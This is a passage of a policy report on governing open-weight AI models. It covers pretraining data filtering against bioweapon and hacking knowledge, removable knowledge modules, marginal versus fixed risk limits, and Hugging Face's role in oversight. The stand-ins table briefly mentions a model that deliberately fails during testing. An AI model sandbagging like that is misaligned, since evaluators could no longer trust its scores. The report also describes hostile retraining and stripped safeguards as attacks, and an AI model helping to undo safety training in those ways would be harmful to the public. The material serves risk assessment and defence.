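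1. They chose a target, biological knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless enough to study. A collection of 24,453 scientific documents defined it.
2. A language model drew up a list of key terms from those documents.
3. A program searched every training document for the terms. About 92% contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
4. A small classifier, which the team had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, judged whether the flagged documents were really about the target.
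5. The team trained new models from scratch on what was left.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A second version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed about 5%. Both versions must have removed a good deal of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

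Anthropic's researchers ran a similar experiment the same year, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each pretraining document for harmfulness, and the team removed those above a threshold (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more useful text.

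The researchers compared several classifiers on test documents written by an AI model, and a large model following written instructions did best. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check behind a small classifier trained on examples. Models trained on data filtered by both knew slightly more about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone reduced that knowledge. The researchers suspect that the test documents were too unlike real training text. A filter's accuracy in a trial is therefore poor evidence that it works, and the developer has to train a model on the filtered data and test that model.

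### How much retraining a filtered model can withstand

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and some on the full set. They then trained the filtered models on documents covering what they had missed, for up to 10,000 updates of the weights and about 300 million tokens. The models still scored low on the biology tests. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred updates at most.

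Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either. This should reassure people who adapt models, since they can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the standard multiple-choice biology test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

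It is less clear how much protection 10,000 steps provides. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do that could also run a longer attack. They think good training text would be harder to get. The harmless text they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous text would need rarer expertise. These requirements would probably stop a lone amateur but not a government weapons programme. Nobody yet knows how good the text would have to be.

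Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. It lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in ordinary science, code or prose. But the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and Chen and colleagues left tests of hostile retraining to future work.

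Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. They suspect that details of implementation matter a great deal, but model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes comparison difficult. From the studies so far, they conclude that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and works poorly on niche topics or on conduct such as toxic language. One explanation, from O'Brien and colleagues, is that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

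Adding training text may improve a model's conduct more than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI during pre-training behaved better, and that the effect persisted through ordinary post-training. Adding the text only in the last tenth of pre-training produced most of the benefit. However, a developer's post-training is a much milder test than an attacker's deliberate attempt to undo the effect.

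### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot tried filtering on a model about 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from both its mid-training data (used between pre-training and post-training) and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

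| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new model gained 47.7 percentage points on K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without the cuts, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The same reduction doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also put the model below DeepSeek's, which fits Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier.

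The effect was modest partly because the cuts came after K3's pre-training, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from scratch.

The overlap between hacking and programming probably matters more. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code and work out where it will fail, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. K3 had the same pre-training as the new model but solved only a third of the tasks, so most of the increase came from later training, even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material from it. Better general skills may also have helped the new model use what K3 had already learned. Similarly, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview for hacking, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, attributes the model's hacking ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

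Biological knowledge is easier to isolate than hacking knowledge because much of it consists of particular facts. A developer can remove most of virology and still have a model that writes good software, but removing everything that teaches hacking would mean removing much of programming, which few developers would consider. A model can also learn hacking by trial and error on a computer, where the result of an attack is immediate, while a biological experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence.

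Moonshot's scores are for the model as released, so they do not show how much of the reduction in hacking ability would remain after retraining. Retraining would have to add only 9.5 points to match the unfiltered version's score. The specialist training behind OpenAegis added 28.5 points on another hacking test, though to a different and weaker model. The reduction may therefore give less protection against someone skilled at retraining models than against someone who uses the model unchanged.

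Another developer took a similar precaution in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training data that excluded collections of exploits, malware code and practical advice for attackers. In tests, Beam could handle standard exploits but not difficult attacks with many steps, which made it about as capable as comparable open-weight models. It is unclear from this result alone how much the filtering contributed, because many other training choices affect the score.

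### Knowledge that arrives later

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An extra safeguard, added after training, prevented this, but nothing the team tried worked against an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the documents.

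O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document can read it without help from a model. This is convincing if one page states the answer, but less convincing if the person has 50 technical papers they cannot understand, because a capable model would be most useful then.

A model might also work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data, and they ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that passed a filter. A reader on the forum LessWrong similarly suggested in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* that future models may rediscover missing knowledge. If so, filtering would be least effective for the most capable models, which need it most. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* were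 too weak to settle this.

### Training a capability so that it can be removed

Filtering also means that a developer would have to train two models to keep some virology from the public while providing it to vaccine researchers who may need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method for getting both from one training run. The company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic.

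Before training starts, the developer sorts the sensitive data by subject and gives the model a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for each subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training changes the module more often than the general weights, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. During training on general text, the method occasionally switches on a module at random so that the model works well with or without it. The developer can then publish the model without the virology module and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted users.

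The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training data. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's knowledge of it nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the removal was highly resistant to later training on the missing material. One GRAM model could match five separately filtered models with a fifth of the computation. A simpler method, filtering the data and then training a detachable add-on for each subject, did about as well in this experiment.

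When half the data was unlabelled, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, because a filter lets unlabelled documents through as ordinary text. Real training sets are never perfectly labelled, so this may be GRAM's main advantage.

Roland and colleagues also tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which offers some evidence on whether larger models fill the gaps. They scored each model by how far through its training an unrestricted model had reached the same level. On this measure, larger models fell further behind in virology after it was removed, and retraining recovered less. But the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone planning an attack, since they cannot get the unrestricted version.

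The researchers call the work preliminary and have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in its products. The tests measured how well a model predicts text about a subject, and predicting text about cybersecurity is very different from breaking into a computer. Deleting a cybersecurity module would also leave the general coding skill that seems to have helped K3.1 Pro. Even so, Amodei has called the approach a promising way to make open-weight models safer, according to a press release from AE Studio.

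If separating subjects into removable modules works in full-size models, a reviewer who found too much virology in a finished model could ask the developer to release it without that module, instead of only approving or refusing the release. The developer could remove only subjects it had separated before training, so someone would still have to consider the dangers before training began.

### What a reviewer could ask before training

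In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how, how much, or how they knew it had worked. A reviewer could start by asking developers those questions and requesting the kind of evidence reported in the filtering studies.

| Question for the developer | Evidence it could show |
|---|---|
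| Which subjects will you remove, and from which phases of training? | The written definition, with samples of removed and retained documents |
| How much does the filter miss? | An expert check of real documents, picked at random from those it let through |
| Will the model know less as a result? | Scores from two small models, one trained with the filter and one without |
| Will the difference last? | Scores after hostile retraining, with the number of steps and the data used |
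| Can the model use dangerous documents that someone gives it? | Scores with the relevant passages supplied |
| What will legitimate users lose? | Scores in neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary biology or defensive security |

The developer could produce all of this before the main training run, because small models take little compute to train. It should not publish everything. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, because a ready-made collection might help an attacker. An outside reviewer could inspect such material in confidence.

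Trials on small models can only forecast how well filtering will work in the finished model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The finished model would therefore still need worst-case testing, partly to check the forecast. For hacking, the reviewer should also ask how much the planned coding practice is likely to raise hacking skill by itself, since removing explicit hacking material left most of the increase in K3.1 Pro's hacking skill.

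These questions are harder to answer when a developer starts from an existing model. A review of K3.1 Pro's data would also have had to cover K3's pre-training, which Moonshot had finished before July. A company that builds on someone else's open weights may be unable to answer them, because few developers publish their training data.

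## Classifying models by added risk or by fixed limits

After a model is tested, somebody has to decide which results are bad enough to keep its weights private. OpenAI and Thinking Machines decided largely by comparing gpt-oss and Inkling with models people could already download. This comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The alternative is a fixed limit that applies whatever else is available. A weak model would pass under either approach, but a strong one could pass under one and fail under the other.

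### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard comparison for judging a model's added risk. Its 25 authors, some of whom worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, adapted it from threat modelling in computer security, where analysts write down who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them. They thought much of the debate about open weights had skipped this analysis. For example, a model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

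They applied their six steps to the automated search for software flaws as follows:

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out. Attackers could use a model to search programs for flaws automatically. They might be lone hackers, small groups or teams backed by a state.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Attackers also have older tools for the job, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks.
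3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. They can run the same search tools before attackers do, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with one. Closed models were not clearly safer either, because a developer watching its users cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
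5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what malware does.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not sharply favour attackers.

They concluded that the added risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the same steps to digitally altered sexual images of real people. People could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and this had already caused harm.

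The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024, and GLM-5.3 can now find flaws and build working exploits. This capability does not show how many criminals have used the model that way, but it makes the old answer to step 4 much less reassuring and casts doubt on the assumption that better models would not favour attackers. Because the 2024 analysis states its assumptions, a later analyst can see which parts of the answer to reconsider.

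Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps of their method and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six had not shown an added risk, but did not claim that the studies were wrong. They also acknowledged that the method does not weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The method also suits some dangers better than others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, and then calculates how much the models add. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline.

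### The government's 2024 report

Five months after Kapoor and colleagues published their method, the US government took up the same idea. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments. Commenters as different as Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the agency to consider marginal risk. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

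- It is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that people can already download.

NTIA aimed to avoid treating open-weight models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also admitted that risks meeting all three conditions were hard to assess with the available evidence.

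NTIA concluded that this evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. The government would fund research, require audits if appropriate, track how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, and prepare to limit access if the danger grew. CAISI has since done some of this monitoring.

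An appendix to the report gives a sample grid for deciding when to act. One axis is how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to get. The suggested response is to restrict some classes of model if an average adult could make the weapon, even from heavily regulated materials, and to do nothing if it would take both a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials.

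NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration. It works more like a fixed limit than a marginal comparison, because its result depends on who could make the weapon, not on how the model compares with competing models.

### The case for fixed limits

Measuring a model's added risk requires a baseline, and developers do not agree on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that different developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline is always the latest model, it rises with each release. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs undetected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a similar warning about small increases in risk over successive open-weight releases.

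If a company withdraws a dangerous closed model, the baseline falls again, but each release of open weights raises it permanently.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparisons with web search or other models can help evaluators measure danger. But it rejects basing the decision to release an open-weight model on how much risk the model adds over the previous release, which it calls a "slippery slope" and bad policy.

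A baseline that moves with competitors' releases also creates bad incentives. GovAI's brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also include in the baseline models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

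A LessWrong post, *Marginal risk is BS*, puts the objection more bluntly. It describes a hypothetical biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Most people would not excuse that laboratory just because others were equally careless.

The comparison is fair for some dangers but not all. A second careless laboratory adds its own 1% chance of an accident, so its marginal risk is high and would count against it. A second open-weight model with the same hacking skill may add very little risk, because an attacker needs only one. But if the danger is that a model escapes control, each new model may add its own risk, much as another laboratory does.

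The main difficulty with a fixed limit is deciding where to put it. GovAI points out that absolute risk is hard to quantify, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. It is much easier to test whether one model is better than another at building exploits than to estimate how many attacks either would cause. Companies have made little progress in setting fixed limits. Every company covered by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for stating, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk it would tolerate.

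A fixed limit on added risk combines the two approaches. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* usually prefers this for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as companies define the baseline clearly. It also favors measuring the increase in harm in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

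### Six releases under two rules

An example with invented numbers shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose the best model that anyone can download scores 30 on a test of how dangerous models are, and each new release scores 4 points more than the one before. Under the marginal rule, a rise of less than 5 points over the best downloadable model is immaterial, so the developer may publish. Under the fixed rule, a developer must withhold the weights of any model that scores above 50.

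| Release | Score | Rise over the best downloadable model | Marginal rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 2 | 38 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 3 | 42 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 4 | 46 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 6 | 54 | 4 | Publish | Withhold |

By the sixth release the score has risen by 24 points, almost five times the increase that would count as material in one step, yet nobody has broken the marginal rule. A developer that had a model scoring 42 at the start could even exploit the rule by publishing two weaker versions first and then releasing the full model as another small step.

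The marginal rule also treats every 4-point rise alike, even though the rise from 46 to 50 might be the one that lets an amateur do what previously took an expert.

Suppose that developers compare their models with the best closed model, which scores 60 when its developer tests it without safeguards. All six releases score lower, so none appears to add any risk. A developer could skip the small steps and publish a model that scored 64, because that is only 4 points above the closed model. The fixed rule would still stop any model that scored above 50.

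The comparison with 60 is misleading because the closed model has safeguards. If attackers can get only 20 points' worth of help from it, the downloadable model at 30 is still the most dangerous one they can use. If they can easily get past the safeguards, the right baseline might be much closer to 60. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to examine how well a closed model's safeguards work instead of assuming that it is safe, which would help here, though someone would have to run the test.

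A baseline from before modern AI would give a third result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines that include the most dangerous models already available from those limited to older technology, such as what people had in 2023. If someone using only the older technology would score 10, the first release adds 24 points and fails. Depending on the baseline, every release or none can therefore pass under the same marginal rule.

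If the baseline doesn't change, a marginal rule works much like a fixed limit. A rule that allows a total rise of 20 points over the original 30 would stop the sixth release, as the limit of 50 does. So the more important choice is whether the baseline changes when somebody publishes another model.

A fixed rule can block releases that would add little danger if one developer ignores it. Suppose a company abroad publishes a model that scores 54, above the limit. Everyone who follows the rule must still withhold similar models. An exception for models no more dangerous than those already published would allow these releases, but it would also let the least careful developer set the limit for everyone. Requiring strong evidence that attackers could already use an equivalent model would make the exception safer, but one reckless release would still weaken the rule.

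### Why the limit is lower for open weights

In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues suggest deciding where to set a limit by considering four dimensions together. They conclude that an open-weight model should reach the limit at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, for what purpose and under whose oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and no single provider can monitor its use |
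| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers, accidents and faults in the model | More people can attack with it or modify it, and all of them get access at once |
| Enabling capability | The skills that a particular kind of harm depends on | Evaluators must count what a well-resourced attacker could draw out by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders can adapt the model too, but they have to keep up with attackers |

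The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates. A model crosses the limit when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on society's resilience.

Filters and access controls block some of the danger from a closed model, so it can be more capable before it crosses the limit. In the invented example, a regulator might allow a closed model up to 65 but an open-weight model only up to 50. It would then let a company offer the guarded model that scores 60 as a service but stop the publication of weights that score 54, because attackers could do more with the weaker model.

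Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people who might misuse a model. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published ways around a model's refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single computer. Professional teams can fully retrain it and build it into larger systems. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result, which ordinary users can then download. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a dangerous modification just because few people can make it.

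The limit can change because it depends partly on resilience. A hacking model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, after companies have fixed the flaws it can find. A limit tied to resilience is better than one that rises whenever a rival publishes a model, because it rises only when people are better protected. However, published weights reach every country at once, including those with weak hospitals and little cybersecurity. The framework does not specify whose resilience counts as that of "the receiving society".

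A developer uses the four dimensions to reach an overall judgment of whether a model belongs in the green, yellow or red zone, but they do not produce a number. Two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model, and one that wanted to publish could rate resilience generously. An outsider would find such a judgment harder to check than a score of 54 against a limit of 50. The developer could reduce the problem by writing down its judgment on each dimension before it sees the test results.

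### Describing the attacker in advance

A test score also depends on what the evaluator assumes about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University and appeared online in August 2026, proposes that developers state these assumptions before testing. They would describe each attacker by six attributes:

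- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the subject, such as biology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time horizon

The paper compares choosing the attacker beforehand to medical trials in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. A developer that chose its attacker afterwards could pick one too weak to do any damage. Choosing beforehand is especially important for open weights, because the developer cannot correct a bad assumption by withdrawing the model.

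The attributes would make it easier to see what an assessment leaves out. OpenAI's description of the attacker it imagined for gpt-oss covers skill and money fairly well, but its estimate of what repeated attempts could achieve shows that the attacker's time also matters. A criminal who has a few days to break into a company poses a different risk from a state agency that can search the same software for a year.

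The answer can also differ between attackers using the same model. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An amateur with no laboratory might not get the same help from it. A statement that a model is "below the limit" therefore means little unless the developer specifies which attackers it considered.

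The paper acknowledges that profiling does not determine how much risk is acceptable, and leaves that question to later work. Profiling also cannot predict which attackers will download the weights, since any of them could. The developer would therefore have to test against several profiles and base its decision on the worst result. The profile of an amateur should include any altered copies of the model that more skilled people are likely to share, or the test will underestimate what the amateur can do.

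This would cost more than a single test, but a developer would not need a separate experiment for every combination of attributes. Testing a few realistic profiles, such as a lone amateur, a criminal group and a state programme, would probably reveal most of the important differences.

### Stand-ins for danger

Detailed assessment is expensive, so governments and developers often use something easier to measure to decide which models need it. Training compute, test scores, developer size and the number of users could all stand in for danger, but each would miss some dangerous models and select some harmless ones for assessment.

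| Stand-in | Dangerous models it would miss | Harmless models it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A small model with specialist training in hacking or biology | A very large model built for weather forecasting or translation |
| Test scores | A model that refuses or deliberately fails during testing, or is dangerous in a way nobody tested | A model that knows textbook biology but cannot help with laboratory work |
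| Developer size | A strong model from a start-up, or a dangerous version made by an individual | A large company's small customer-service model |
| Number of users | A rarely downloaded model in the hands of one capable group | A popular model for summarising emails |

Training compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can ask about the training data while there is still time to change it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, not from size alone. OpenAegis, the specialist version of Qwen 3.5, outscored larger models at reproducing software flaws. A threshold based only on the original training run would miss much of this progress.

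The number of parameters has similar weaknesses. The executive order behind NTIA's report covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which could exclude a smaller but dangerous model. It also required a model to have serious dangerous capabilities or be easy to modify to have them, so large harmless models were not covered. A model counted even if safeguards blocked those capabilities.

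Test scores are closer to what people worry about, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before deployment do not reliably predict risk in the real world. A model trained to help defenders find flaws may also score as highly as one trained for attackers, because both need similar skills. The defensive model could still do harm if criminals can download it, but its benefits may be much greater. The review by Paskov and colleagues also showed that there is often no suitable score to use.

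A developer's size is a better guide to whether it can afford tests than to whether its models need them. Revenue is particularly misleading for open-weight models, since developers give the weights away. Size is still a reasonable basis for deciding who pays for tests, and a government could pay to test a small developer's model if other signs suggested it was dangerous.

The number of users matters for harms that are individually small but common, such as bad medical advice. A fault that harms one person in 100,000 matters much more in a model with 50 million users than in one with 500. The number matters less for a biological attack, which one group could carry out with one copy. It is also zero before release, when the developer has to decide, and nobody can count private copies later. Download figures from Hugging Face help, but a company that downloads a model once for 10,000 employees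 counts the same as a student who downloads it and never opens it.

A regulator could use compute to select models for a quick first test, and give a full worst-case assessment to those with worrying results. It would also need a way to include smaller models, such as those trained specifically on hacking or virology. This would let the regulator exempt a large translation model after the first test and still fully assess a small model trained to design viruses.

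## Whether hosts, deployers and users can carry assessment duties

Someone has to apply any limit on dangerous capability, whether fixed or relative. Buytaert's principle that each actor is responsible for what it controls leaves much of that work to people who act after a model is published. They can do it only if they can see a danger, check it and stop it.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can check | What it can stop |
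|---|---|---|---|
| Host that stores weights | Files, descriptions, download counts | Malware, banned content, missing licences | Further downloads from its own site |
| Host that runs models | Requests and answers on its service | Signs of misuse | Requests and accounts on its service |
| Adapter | Its own training data, and the model before and after | Whether its changes weakened the refusals | Publication of its own version |
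| Deployer | Its product and the records of its use | Permissions, data access, outputs | Use of its own product |
| User | Their own requests and the answers | Whether an answer is good enough to act on | Their own actions |

When someone runs a private copy on their own machine, nobody else in the table can see what they do with it.

### What hosts look for

Hugging Face scans every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository (the folder in which people publish a model) and warns users about unsafe files, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Carreira and Quintero report in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that VirusTotal, a security service, also continuously scans more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories.

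These scans protect the person downloading the file from hidden programs that some model files can carry, which run when someone opens the file. They do not measure what the model can do. A model that is very good at designing cyberattacks would pass, since its weights are only numbers.

Hugging Face's content rules deal more directly with misuse. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the rules, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company can remove files and suspend accounts, and users who want to upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material must first take steps to reduce that risk. The requirement on users is a kind of assessment duty, though a narrow one.

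The site relies heavily on user reports to find violations, according to *Monet* (2026), a study of image models adapted for harmful services. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, as described in Hugging Face's *Moderation*. User reports can work for a model that openly advertises forbidden images, but few visitors could tell from a model's page that it was unusually good at virology.

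A host that runs models can do more, because it can filter requests and outputs. Hugging Face runs models through Spaces, small apps that people build and offer on its site. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined popular image-editing Spaces. Of the requests monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Hugging Face prohibits such images without the person's consent, but AI Forensics found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. The audit relied partly on an AI model's judgments and left out private Spaces.

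A letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress then asked Hugging Face what review it had done before such a Space became public. The European Commission said it was examining the findings, according to the news service MLex. Filtering is technically possible here, so a duty on hosts that run models seems realistic, even if it would cost them money.

### Two million repositories

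*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2025. Testing each for one hour would take a single machine about 245 years, but 1,000 machines could finish in three months. A well-funded host could therefore run simple automated checks on all of them.

Worst-case tests take much more computing time. Repeating the 17-hour, two-chip retraining attack from *Deep Ignorance* on every repository would take more than 8,000 years of chip time. A host could avoid most of this by starting with popular models and skipping plain copies, but an attacker needs only one obscure model that the host never tested.

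Deleting a model from Hugging Face may also achieve little, because other people have often republished it and their copies remain available. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other accounts had repackaged each one in compressed form an average of 2.4 times, and some copies were on separate services such as Ollama. *Monet* describes a site that archives models removed elsewhere and stores many of the files on Hugging Face itself.

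The same study by 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. A host could therefore make altered models harder for casual users to find by watching the largest redistributors. It would have to watch more closely than Hugging Face did in 2025, when *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models without safeguards on the site, only 16.52% of which the platform had flagged.

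### How use restrictions disappear

A developer can try to pass duties on by publishing rules for using its model, but most don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 21.2% referred to a use policy. About 61% came with permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights and so leave little room for restrictions.

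Even a written policy may not bind anyone. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. Chae and colleagues add that developers usually have no practical way to detect violations.

Xu and colleagues asked whether the restrictions at least remain visible when people adapt a model and upload the result. They collected licence information from every repository in their snapshot and identified 1,033,781 links between models and their derivatives. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions through up to ten steps of adaptation. They used a program to detect such restrictions in each licence. In a test on 200 licences with verified labels, 96% of the licences it flagged had restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that had them.

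The visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% of models would still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

The researchers also measured how often the public record contained enough evidence to determine a model's status. It did for 38% of models one step from the original, 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. The researchers call seven steps the "governance horizon", beyond which at least 80% of models lack sufficient evidence.

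This happens because an adapted model inherits its abilities through the weights, but it carries the restrictions only if the person uploading it repeats them. In Python packages, by contrast, restrictions weakened over the first two steps and then levelled off, which Xu and colleagues attribute to software declaring its dependencies in machine-readable form.

They also simulated rules that a host could impose. Making unlabelled models inherit their ancestors' restrictions did not move the horizon when the rule reached fewer than half of those models. Many unlabelled models have no labelled ancestor to inherit from. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive default when no ancestor had one, worked better. The horizon moved to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 steps at 75%.

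A host could impose such a requirement without testing any models, so it is one of the more practical duties proposed for hosts. But the study covers one site on one date, and it measures what people can read, not what a court would enforce. People can also ignore a visible ban on making weapons.

### Tracing an unlabelled model

When the label is missing, researchers can sometimes work out a model's origin from the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe three approaches:

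- **Watermarks** are hidden signatures that a developer builds into a model. Compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current ones undetectable.
- **Heritage inference** compares the weights of two models to see whether they are related. Comparing one pair is cheap, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods do not handle models merged from several parents.
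- **Proof of training** uses cryptography to show how a developer trained a model, for example that it left out certain data. This currently takes too much computing power for large models.

These tracing methods could make host checks more useful. If Hugging Face recognised an unlabelled file as a version of GLM-5.3, it could attach existing test results and warn people about the model's hacking capabilities. However, Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing methods in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models. Tracing identifies the model, not the person running it. It also requires access to a copy of the model or at least to its outputs, and investigators would have neither if an attacker kept an altered model private.

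### Why an adapted model needs its own tests

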